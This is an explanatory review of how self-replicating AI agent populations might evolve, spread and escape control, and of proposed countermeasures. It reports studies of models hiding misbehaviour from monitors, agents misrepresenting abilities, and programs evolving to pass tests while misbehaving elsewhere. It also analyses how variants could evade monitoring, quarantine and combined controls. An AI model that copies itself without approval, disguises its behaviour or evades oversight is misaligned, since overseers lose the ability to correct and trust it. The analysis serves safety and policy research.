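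Being noticed probably hinders the spread of software more than destroying the host does. Kennedy (2023) argues in *Death is overrated* that this is often true of diseases too. He calculates that if harming people limited a virus's spread mainly by killing them, a cold virus that spread 1 percent better could succeed even if it killed about 1 percent of the people it infected. No such cold virus has ever spread. Kennedy suggests that visibly ill people meet fewer others, which holds back the more severe strains.

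If the main danger to a harmful replica is detection, selection acts only against harm that the machine's owner notices. A replica that made a computer unusable would soon lose it, but one that worked at night and used the computer to defraud strangers might last for years. The trade-off therefore suggests that infections would be hard to notice, but not that they would be harmless.

### Shared resources

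AI replicas would all depend on electricity, networks and the people who maintain them, but selection could still favour variants that damage these things. A variant that overused a shared network would gain all the extra copies, while the harm would be spread across every variant. It would therefore outcompete variants that used the network less. Selection acts only on current differences in copying, so it could favour overuse even if the damage later harmed the whole population.

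Experiments with language models show how selection can favour strategies that leave the whole group worse off. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to write either selfish or collective strategies for games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. In one game, every contribution to a common fund doubled in value, and the group shared the fund equally. In a group of 64, a player who contributed one unit got back only 2/64, or about 0.03 units, from that contribution, although everyone would have doubled their money if all had contributed. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players as a whole did badly.

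What selection favours also depends on whom the agents compete with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which groups had to raise enough money to reduce the risk of a disaster. When selection compared only the members of one small group, it favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often than when the researchers picked models at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, another model did better when the risk was moderate or high, unless selection was weak.

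Punishment can make cooperation advantageous. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports a trial with eight agents in which those that refused to contribute took over by the second round when punishment had no explicit cost. When being punished cost six times as much as punishing, a cooperative strategy took over. The model may also matter. Pilgrim and colleagues describe earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation increased over ten generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those using GPT-4o.

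Neither cooperation nor exploitation won in every experiment, and none of the experiments tested agents that copied themselves. But a rogue population would resemble the settings in which exploitation won. Millions of copies would share a network or power grid, each would have a negligible effect on it, and no one would punish overuse unless some replicas policed the others. Copies that had not diverged might still cooperate because they shared the same instructions.

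### From nuisance to catastrophe

Stolen computing power is the smallest harm and the easiest to explain, because every replica needs a computer to run on. This harm requires only that copies spread faster than people remove them. The owners' machines would slow down and they would pay for the extra electricity, but that alone would be only a nuisance.

Self-replicating agents could congest networks without being hostile if many copies each made many requests. Willis and colleagues mention that AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect training data from websites, have already accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Self-replicating agents could do the same on a larger scale. This would draw attention to them, so congestion is more likely in a fast early outbreak than in a population that has evolved to stay hidden.

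Fraud would spread through selection only if it led to more copies, for instance by paying for servers. A replica that stole money but could not spend it would gain no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. Those agents changed by rewriting their own instructions, without any selection among them. The result makes it plausible that agents would discover profitable deception, but current agents' difficulty in earning money and passing identity checks remains an obstacle.

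In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Ulrich describes scenarios in the middle of this range. In one, companion chatbots seek resources while their users become dependent on them. In another, trading bots operate through legally registered companies and enter important market infrastructure. Neither scenario requires general intelligence. Both are exploratory stories, which can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is. Both also depend on money, affection or legal standing that people supply and could withdraw.

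Infrastructure failures would be much more serious. They would occur only if copies reached systems that many people depend on and the damage spread faster than operators could isolate it. Selection would not specifically favour this, because a computer that controls a power station is only one more machine to run on. A replica could still cause such a failure by accident if it overloaded or crashed that computer.

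A single failure would rarely be a catastrophe. Operators can disconnect infected machines and restore service, as they did after past computer worms. Mass deaths would require failures in many essential systems at once, lasting until food, water or medical care ran out. A long power cut would also shut down many of the replicas. Published arguments lack an explanation of how a population of limited agents would keep essential systems from recovering while losing its own machines.

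A population of self-replicating AIs would have to add machines to take energy that people need. A replica on a captured computer mostly displaces the owner's work, and the computer uses electricity whoever controls it. A million added data-centre GPUs, at an assumed one kilowatt each, would use one gigawatt. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and far too little to deprive humanity of electricity.

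Müller and colleagues expect an efficient replicator to go much further, but to do so the population would have to get people to build chips and power stations for it, or learn to build them itself. People might gradually build them if the agents earned money and data-centre companies expanded to serve them, though people could still ration electricity once homes and hospitals ran short. To build them itself, the population would need control of mines, factories and transport, which is hard to imagine without abilities close to AGI.

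### A scenario of repeated failures

The forum post *AI Evolution, Catastrophic Variants, and Cyclical Control* describes a scenario in which catastrophe occurs without a single dominant AI. A dangerous variant appears and does limited but significant damage, and governments jointly tighten regulation. As memory of the damage fades, competition leads companies to relax their restrictions, and another variant appears. With each cycle, AI becomes more deeply embedded in society and people become less able to recover.

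The scenario assumes that AI systems vary on their own, compete for limited resources, and exist in large enough numbers for rare variants to appear. It also assumes that companies give the most useful systems the most access. A variant becomes catastrophic only if it is connected to infrastructure, can act without approval, can do large-scale damage, and reacts faster than people.

The post treats dangerous variants as random events that occur at a rate λ. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one in t years is

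P = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of a dangerous variant appearing within 50 years is about 63 percent. To cause a catastrophe, that variant would also have to gain the access it needed. If one in ten did, the chance of a catastrophic variant over the same period would be about 10 percent. The post gives no evidence for the 2 percent rate or the one-in-ten figure, and its author asks readers where the model fails to connect dangerous variation with the power to do catastrophic harm.

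The post's condition for stability is also too weak. It requires people to regain control at least as fast as dangerous variants appear. If a dangerous variant appeared after an average of ten years of control, and regaining control took another ten, the condition would be met, yet people would be without control half the time. If regaining control took one year, they would be without it about 9 percent of the time, so the speed of recovery matters as much as how often variants appear.

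The assumption that recovery gets harder with each cycle also needs more support. Defences improved after the worm outbreaks of the early 2000s, and major worms became rarer. AI could break this pattern if companies came to depend on systems they could not safely switch off. The post makes a reasonable case that companies would come to depend on such systems because they are useful, but it does not show that this dependence would grow faster than defences improve.

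## Why a changing population is harder to control than a fixed model

Defences usually improve because people have time to study a threat. Most AI safety practice assumes they will have that time, because it treats a model as a finished product. It also assumes that the results of tests done before release will stay true, that developers can fix faults they find later, and that the operator can withdraw the model if a fix isn't enough. All four assumptions fail for a lineage of replicas that keeps changing, but the last two already fail for an open-weight model that never changes.

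### What safety practice assumes

| Assumption | Fixed model on a company's servers | Fixed open-weight model | Changing lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can test it before release | Yes | Yes | Only the first agent |
| The result still holds afterwards | Yes | Yes, if users keep the same weights and harness | No, because descendants may behave differently |
| The developer can fix faults | Yes, for every user at once | Only for users who install the new version | No |
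| The operator can withdraw it | Yes | No | No, and defenders may not recognise altered copies |

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't delete their copies or make them install a corrected version. This is true even if the model never evolves. But when all the copies are the same, defenders can study one for as long as they need and find a defence that works against the rest. When a lineage keeps changing, what defenders learn from a copy captured in March may not apply to the copies running in June.

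The later members of a lineage also have no obvious time for testing, because nobody releases them. An agent makes an altered copy, which starts running. Rana and Singh accept that testing for deception and monitoring products after release are necessary, but they argue that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and be selected across deployments.

Selection can make a test result out of date even if no individual agent changes. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows this mathematically. Suppose that in a population of 100 agents, 99 take 1 percent of their opportunities to make an unauthorised copy, and the other takes 10 percent. The average is 1.09 percent, which is below a safety limit of 2 percent. If the riskier variant spreads as quickly as the faster variant in the earlier worked example, the average exceeds the limit after about 73 days and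 eventually approaches 10 percent.

Good behaviour can also fade once people stop selecting for it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that reproduce at different rates depending on how people treat them. In the model, when human restrictions end, selection favours whatever behaviour then reproduces best, and the behaviour the restrictions had established gradually erodes. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that a test done under human control would remain accurate for a lineage that had escaped.

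### How control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues make a stronger claim in a passage that Boudry quotes. They write that an imperfect containment measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it creates the strongest selection pressure for getting around it. They apply this argument to evolvable AI whenever the control is not "100% efficient".

The main example is antibiotic resistance. A few bacteria may already carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic, so the drug doesn't have to cause one. The drug kills their competitors, which leaves the survivors more food and space, and the next population descends mostly from them.

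Pesticides select for resistance in the same way. Suppose one insect in a million resists a spray that kills 90 percent of ordinary insects but only 10 percent of resistant ones. Each spraying multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects by nine. If the insects breed true and their numbers recover between sprayings, resistant insects make up about a third of the population after six sprayings and more than four-fifths after seven. If the spray killed 99 percent of ordinary insects instead, they would make up more than four-fifths after only four. A more effective control therefore selects for resistance faster, if the population survives it.

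If defenders deleted every AI replica that matched a known description, replicas that had changed enough not to match would survive and pass the change on to their copies. A replica that survived only because its machine was switched off at the time would have no such advantage to pass on.

### Tests and penalties as selection pressures

A test can also select for escape if its result determines which individuals reproduce. Charles Ofria, a co-creator of Avida, discovered this by accident. He wanted to study how the system's self-copying programs evolve to tolerate harmful mutations, without them also evolving to copy themselves faster. He had Avida pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

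Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. They replicated quickly only in the main population. He then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that earned them extra speed. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still outpace its parent afterwards.

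The programs were short strings of instructions and had no awareness of being tested. Mutations happened to make some of them behave differently in the test, and Ofria's rule deleted the others. He eventually stopped relying on a separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

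This is clear evidence that selection can produce something that looks like deception without any intent. It applies less directly to a test that a company runs once before releasing a model, because a single test gives selection little chance to act. Ofria tested every mutant, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that tests version after version and builds each new one from those that pass. The problem here is that repeated testing changes what is being tested. Behavioural tests also have other limits, such as missing rare failures.

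Penalties can have a similar effect. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that when evaluators make mistakes, real compliance wins only if penalties are neither too weak nor too strong. As an invented example, suppose a compliant variant of an AI system makes 80 copies in a given time, and evaluators wrongly penalise 10 percent of them. An openly uncooperative variant makes 100, and they penalise 90 percent. A third variant puts effort into looking compliant, so it makes only 75, but they penalise 2 percent.

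| Chance that a penalised copy is removed | Compliant copies left | Uncooperative copies left | Disguised copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 91 | 75 |
| 50% | 76 | 55 | 74 |
| 100% | 72 | 10 | 73.5 |

Weak penalties leave the uncooperative variant ahead, and the harshest penalties put the disguised variant slightly ahead because they also remove compliant copies by mistake. If evaluators wrongly penalised only 2 percent of compliant copies, the compliant variant would beat the disguised one at every level of penalty.

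AI training provides some evidence of disguise. In a 2025 study cited by Lo and Zhao, Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened in training, not in a population of replicas, but in both cases the penalty falls only on what evaluators can see.

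But imperfect control doesn't always favour escape, because people can also influence AI systems by choosing which ones to help. In Lo and Zhao's model, a shared failure occasionally hits every copy in a lineage, and people prefer to restore copies that have been useful to them. Being useful takes resources that a copy could have used to reproduce, but it makes the copy more likely to be restored. Suppose that failures occur in 2 percent of training and deployment cycles, being useful takes 10 percent of a copy's resources, and people offer no other reward. Selection then favours a lineage in which up to 20 percent of copies are useful to people.

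People could easily lose this influence. With the same figures, selection would favour no useful copies if people directed their help correctly less than about 86 percent of the time. This would also happen, even with perfect judgement, if the lineage could restore by itself about a fifth as many copies as people could. The figures come from a model, not data, but the reasoning suggests that this kind of control could work on AI that depends on people and would have little effect on a lineage that can repair itself.

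### One copy in a million

Selection can only favour a resistant variant if one exists. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to resist a certain control, independently of the others. The probability that a million copies include at least one that resists is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If one copy in a million is resistant to a countermeasure, a population of three million has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one resistant copy. The chance is 12 percent for a population of 133,000, the estimated size of a large botnet of household devices based on Zhou and Freeman's figures. Bacterial infections can involve billions of cells, so they are much more likely to contain rare resistance than an AI population of that size.

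The calculation depends on the copies being different. If a million copies are identical, either all of them resist or none do, and the chance that they all do is still one in a million. The identical and varied populations each contain one resistant copy on average, but a control is far more likely to eliminate the identical population.

Defenders can improve their chances by using two controls at once. If one copy in a million resists each control, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one copy in a trillion resists both. A population of a million copies then has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a copy. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once for the same reason.

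The controls have to operate at the same time. If defenders use one until it fails and then switch to the other, there is a 63 percent chance that some copy resists the first. If its descendants grow back to a million, there is again a 63 percent chance that one of them resists the second. The population therefore has about a 40 percent chance of escaping both, compared with one in a million if it had faced them together. The controls also have to cover the same machines. Otherwise, a lineage can evolve resistance to one control on devices that lack the other, before it has to face both.

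Even a weak correlation between the two kinds of resistance makes the combined controls much less effective. If 1 percent of the copies that resist one control also resist the other, the chance that a million copies include one resistant to both rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

AI agents could make such a connection by reasoning or by sharing components. A mutation that protects a bacterium from one drug usually doesn't protect it from a drug that works differently. But an agent that could work out why other copies keep disappearing might be able to deal with several causes at once, so resistance to each would depend on the same general ability. Agents could also share components, as bacteria share resistance genes. If one lineage had a tool that defeated one control and another lineage had a tool that defeated a second, an exchange could produce an agent with both,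 without either lineage having to develop both tools itself. The controls may be connected too, for instance if two monitoring systems rely on the same records.

Reasoning could also produce resistance sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution after an environment changes. Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out very rare, because it must first spread. Populations that pass on what they learn don't have this problem. When learning is effective enough, agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt faster still. But even in the most favourable case, the extra speed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10.

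Their model also has a result that favours defenders. Agents that judge their variants by the wrong measure converge on the wrong behaviour, and searching more only gets them there faster. A rogue agent could easily make this mistake, for example by counting how many copies it had started instead of how many were still running a week later. Selection would eventually correct the error, since it works on what survives, but this might be slow. The advantage over bacteria therefore depends on agents that learn well and measure the right thing, and small models on cheap devices may do neither.

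### Why control need not be perfect

Müller and colleagues are right that an imperfect control favours any variant that can get around it, but such a control can still work. If defenders remove copies faster than the copies reproduce, the population dies out unless a resistant variant appears first.

How likely that is depends on the number of copies that ever exist. Suppose defenders start with N copies, and each leaves R successors on average, where R is less than 1. The original copies and all their descendants add up to N ÷ (1 − R). If one copy in a million is resistant, the chance of at least one resistant copy before the population dies out is as follows:

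| Copies when the control begins | Each leaves 0.5 successors | Each leaves 0.9 successors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 86% | More than 99.9% |

These are upper limits on the chance of escape, because a single resistant copy may be lost by chance before it multiplies. Acting early makes the most difference. A control that halves a population of 1,000 in each generation is very likely to end it, but the same control would probably fail against a million copies. A weak control is worse than a strong one here because the population takes longer to die out and produces more variants in the meantime. Stronger controls do select for resistance faster, but this is less of a worry because they also leave less time for resistance to appear.

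Smallpox shows that imperfect control can succeed. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a campaign that never vaccinated everyone. A disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so if each case would otherwise infect five people, preventing more than four in five of those infections is enough. Health workers did much of this prevention by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them.

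The smallpox virus never evolved a way around the vaccine, partly because it changed slowly and partly because the vaccine prompts the immune system to attack many parts of the virus at once, somewhat like a combination of drugs. It also helped that smallpox had no animal host from which it could return, its rash made cases easy to find, and survivors were immune.

AI lineages would lack most of these weaknesses. They could change within hours, and an infected device might show no symptoms. A cleaned machine could be infected again unless defenders also fixed the flaw that let the AI in. Anyone can also keep the weights of an open-weight model on a disk and start it again years later, whereas smallpox virus now officially exists in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

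The most serious difference would be a continuing supply of new unauthorised copies. Cadotte proves that these copies can keep increasing even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, provided that a growing authorised population keeps producing more of them. Suppose each unauthorised copy leaves half a successor per generation. If authorised agents accidentally produce ten new ones per generation, the number settles at 20. If the authorised population and its accidents both double every generation, the number of unauthorised copies eventually doubles every generation too. Removing unauthorised copies would then never be enough, and people would have to stop the accidents. Animals that carry a human disease have the same effect, because they keep reintroducing it to people.

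Boudry points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated, after centuries of effort. (He means human diseases, since rinderpest, a cattle disease, has also been eradicated.) The eradication of smallpox shows that control can work without being perfect, but the many diseases that remain suggest that imperfect control usually reduces a population without eliminating it.

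In some ways, though, AI would be easier to eradicate than a virus. Vaccinators had to reach people one at a time, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a few days. Replicas also need suitable hardware, and those descended from the same model may share flaws for many generations.

The comparison with a single antibiotic leaves out that defenders also adapt. A drug stays the same while bacteria evolve, but medicine as a whole also changes. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews methods of designing drugs, therapies and vaccines to suppress the evolution of escape, instead of responding after it happens. For AI, this would mean predicting which variants a defence would favour and preparing for them before using it.

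Some methods of slowing resistance in pests would not work on AI replicas. Farmers who grow crops that produce their own insecticide often plant some ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects survive. These insects mate with the few resistant ones and dilute the resistance. AI replicas don't need to mate, so leaving some machines undefended would only give them more places to run.

Boudry predicts a lasting arms race, arguing that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, that predators rarely kill all their prey, and that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI working for the defenders. He concedes that humans are an exception, having wiped out several species of large animals, but says that was a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a population of limited agents would win outright,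 but it gives less reassurance about the damage they could do along the way, because a parasite can do great harm for centuries without wiping out its host.

The arms race would also be uneven. Defenders can reason, share what they learn and test new defences before using them, while natural selection does these things badly or not at all. But improved defences don't protect neglected household devices that never receive them.

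## What has been proposed to prevent it

Müller and colleagues want regulators to prevent an arms race with evolving AI while preserving the benefits of powerful AI systems. They propose controlling which systems can replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and escape from human control become disadvantages. Computer-security researchers mostly propose making machines harder to take over.

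### Controlling reproduction

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the strictest proposal is complete central human control over AI reproduction. For example, an AI agent could not start a lasting copy of itself until a person approved. Its operator could enforce this rule by withholding the accounts and permissions the agent would need to rent a server.

It is less clear whether the rule also covers copying by people. If it does, it would prohibit open-weight models, because their developers cannot control who copies them. The rule would also come too late for models that are already public, including the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment.

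*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which how openly a model is released depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For example, a developer might first offer a model through an API, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if safety test results were still good. Safety practices differ widely between developers and countries, and there are no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release weights.

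Such a system would need much better testing than most open-weight models now get. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices it checked for, and most met none. People who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as the US standards agency NIST (2026) points out, so tests for self-replication would also have to measure what the model can do without them.

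Complete central control would have serious drawbacks. It would rule out open-weight models, which let outside researchers study AI directly and let people use it without sending their data to a company. The controller would also have enormous power, and its mistakes could affect every system. Control doesn't have to be perfect to work, so a narrower rule might provide much of the protection. It would ban the release of agents built to replicate and require a person's approval for any lasting copy. Criminals would ignore the rule, but it would reduce accidental releases, which matters because a steady supply of new unauthorised copies can sustain a population that would otherwise die out.

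### Records and signatures for inherited changes

Drawing on the idea of variants as genetic material, Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, deployment settings, and the reward models that score an AI's output during training. If one agent started making unauthorised copies, investigators could use the records to find every other agent that had inherited the same prompt or adapter.

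Another proposal is to require every variant of an agent to be signed and revocable. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, but anyone can check. If the file changes, the signature no longer matches. A company that hosts models could refuse to run any agent without a valid signature, and a developer could revoke the signature of a variant that turned out to be dangerous.

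Requiring signatures would work best for agents that depend on a hosted model, because the host can check them. It would do little against an agent that runs its own weights on a captured machine, where no one would check. It would also be difficult to apply to agents that learn as they work. If a person has to sign every edit to an agent's notes, the agent becomes impractical, but if software signs the edits automatically, the signature no longer shows that anyone has reviewed them. Developers could require signatures only for the prompt and tools, but then agents could still pass on unreviewed changes in their notes.

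Rana and Singh would make release conditional on several other rules. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would run in isolated environments, and an independent system would log their riskier actions. Developers would have to run shutdown tests, specified in advance, to check that an agent still accepts correction in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

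### Which products could evolve

Applying these rules to every chatbot would be a heavy burden, so Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. The assessment covers at least five properties, which the table applies to a generic coding agent. The agent calls a hosted model, saves notes and scripts in a customer's project, and can start helper agents for parts of a job.

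| Property | In the coding agent | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating copies or new instances by itself | It starts helpers, but they stop when the job ends. | Partly |
| Passing on prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies | Later sessions load the notes and scripts that earlier ones saved. | Yes |
| Ways to vary | It rewrites its notes and writes new scripts. | Yes |
| Selection pressure | Customers copy setups that work well, and the seller keeps the versions that customers prefer. | Yes, through people |
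| Access to an environment | It can use the web, a command line and perhaps the customer's cloud account. | Yes |

An ordinary product can therefore have most of the properties without being close to escaping. This agent can't make lasting copies without a person, but a customer could change that by giving it a cloud account, a budget and an instruction to keep a service running.

The five properties together would not be enough unless they were connected. For example, if every new instance started from the seller's original files, nothing the agent had learned would reach its copies. An evaluator could test the connection by changing a note in one instance, then checking whether the change reached the instances it started and affected how many more those instances started. Rana and Singh criticise the lack of measurable thresholds for evolvable AI but don't say how much of each property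 would be too much. Their release rules partly avoid this problem by banning particular actions outright.

### Changing what developers reward

Developers could also try to breed AI that is easier to control. According to Qubit's Hungarian news report *Szathmáry Eörs*, Müller and colleagues think the push for greater cognitive ability may favour AI that evades control, but reshaping the selection pressures could still change this.

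In the earlier example of the bluffing assistant, users noticed a quarter of the bluffs, so honesty was the better strategy only if the penalty for each noticed bluff outweighed three approvals. If the company hired reviewers who caught half of the bluffs, a penalty of just over one approval would be enough. Better checking therefore makes honesty the better strategy without very harsh penalties, which can favour disguise.

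Boudry thinks companies already have good reasons to breed for obedience. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. The higher scores are encouraging, but they could partly reflect models that behave well only when tested, as Ofria's programs in Avida did. Rewards also affect only AI whose reproduction people still control. Once a lineage escaped, its developer's preferences would matter only through the traits it started with.

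### Making the environment harder to spread through

Measures that protect machines would still work after an escape. Guan and colleagues suggest finding better ways to detect AI-driven worms, dividing networks into isolated parts, and making wider use of "zero trust" security, in which a machine must prove its right to access a service even from inside the network. They also suggest adapting their own worm to find and fix security flaws, though fixing any one flaw would be less effective against a worm that can devise another attack.

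Household devices need different measures, since few owners monitor them. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) lists the defences that Zhou and Freeman recommend. Internet providers could watch for large transfers of model files and for devices scanning the network, and then restrict or quarantine the infected ones. Manufacturers could ship devices with safer default settings. The United Kingdom already bans default passwords on such devices, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*

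Quarantine worked fairly well against the Mirai botnet. Quarantining infected homes cleared 92 percent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 percent when providers did not notify customers, according to Zhou and Freeman's figures, reported by NDTV. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, they would have lasted 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification.

In the earlier calculation, an AI population that doubled every 3 days would shrink only if copies lasted less than about 4.3 days. Quarantine this effective would therefore not stop the growth, but going from 10 machines to 1.8 million would take about eight months instead of three. If safer devices also prevented 22 percent of new infections, the population would shrink. Without the quarantine, safer devices would have to prevent 58 percent to have the same effect.

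Real results could be worse than calculated. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which probably explains why so many infections disappeared without notification, but an AI that had saved its files to the device could survive a restart. The calculation also assumes that every provider takes part and starts as soon as a device is infected.

Cybernews reports that Zhou and Freeman advise people to harden their systems but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". Preparation would include keeping backups that an infected network cannot reach, making sure that hospitals and power companies can work while they replace their computers, and treating the clean-up of household devices as permanent work.

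### Company policies and the law

Self-replication no longer triggers Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 safeguards or delays an OpenAI release. According to Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic made its change in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI made its change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework.

Palisade's summary does not give the companies' reasons for the changes, but one could argue that an agent does little harm if it can copy itself only onto machines it already controls. On this argument, a dangerous agent would also have to break into well-protected computers, and a company's limits on hacking ability might catch such a model anyway. But spreading through poorly protected devices takes much less skill, so a model could be capable of it while staying below a limit meant for attacks on major targets.

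A company can keep studying a risk after removing its threshold for it. Zhou and Freeman's experiments came from Anthropic, which now also publishes Risk Reports. Anthropic describes the first as an evaluation of catastrophic risk in several categories that considers both its models' capabilities and its safeguards. A threshold was meant to oblige the company to delay a model, whereas research and reports can identify a danger without requiring a delay. Not everyone has downgraded the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an assessment of recent leading models, treats self-replication as one of seven critical risks, along with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and others.

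A company's policies apply only to its own models. The agents that copied their own weights in experiments were built on open-weight models, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have prevented those experiments by holding back a release.

Rana and Singh criticise governance frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and NIST's risk-management framework, for overlooking evolving populations. Recital 110 of the AI Act does list models that make copies of themselves among the risks that general-purpose AI might pose, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties by themselves.

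### Precaution and cost

Müller and colleagues want regulators to act now, before the danger is "conspicuously imminent". They argue that nobody can be confident about the timing, because AI companies disclose too little and AI could abruptly accelerate its own development. For this reason, they invoke the precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration. Boudry thinks uncontrolled evolution is further off and also objects to the principle itself.

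He objects that people who argue for precaution count the dangers of a new technology but tend to ignore the harm of doing without it. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and the ban on Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although he says the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused.

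In each of these cases, people lost something of great value. They would lose much less if AI agents could not copy themselves without permission, because an operator who wants more copies can approve them. Boudry's objection is therefore much stronger against broad restrictions on AI than against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which he endorses. He also notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible.

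The disagreement about timing matters less for cheap measures. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm would cause $100 billion in damage. Suppose some measure would halve the chance of one. Someone who thought the chance was 2 percent a year should be willing to pay up to $1 billion a year for the measure, and someone who thought it was 0.1 percent should still pay up to $50 million. These probabilities are invented, but both people could support a measure that cost $10 million, even though they differ twentyfold about the risk.

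Safer household devices are worthwhile on either view, since they also protect people from ordinary botnets. Strict rules for experiments on self-replication are worthwhile too, because those experiments could cause accidental releases. Guan and colleagues call for common standards and safe testing facilities for such research, which only a small number of laboratories would have to adopt. Requiring approval for lasting copies would also take little extra work, at least for companies that already keep track of what their agents run.

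The case for requiring lineage records is less clear. Keeping them would burden developers whose agents never replicate, but investigators could not reconstruct them after an outbreak. Requiring them only for agents that can start lasting copies and pass on changes would remove most of that burden and still cover the systems that could evolve.

The two views lead to different policies mainly on whether to restrict open-weight models. If feral AI is decades away, restrictions would sacrifice large benefits for little protection. If it is a year or two away, every capable model released in the meantime is another that someone could turn into a self-replicating one, deliberately or by accident. Governments could agree in advance to tighten the rules when tests reach a certain result. If they waited until a small model could copy itself across protected devices without help, they could not recall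 the models already released, so the trigger would have to be an earlier warning sign.
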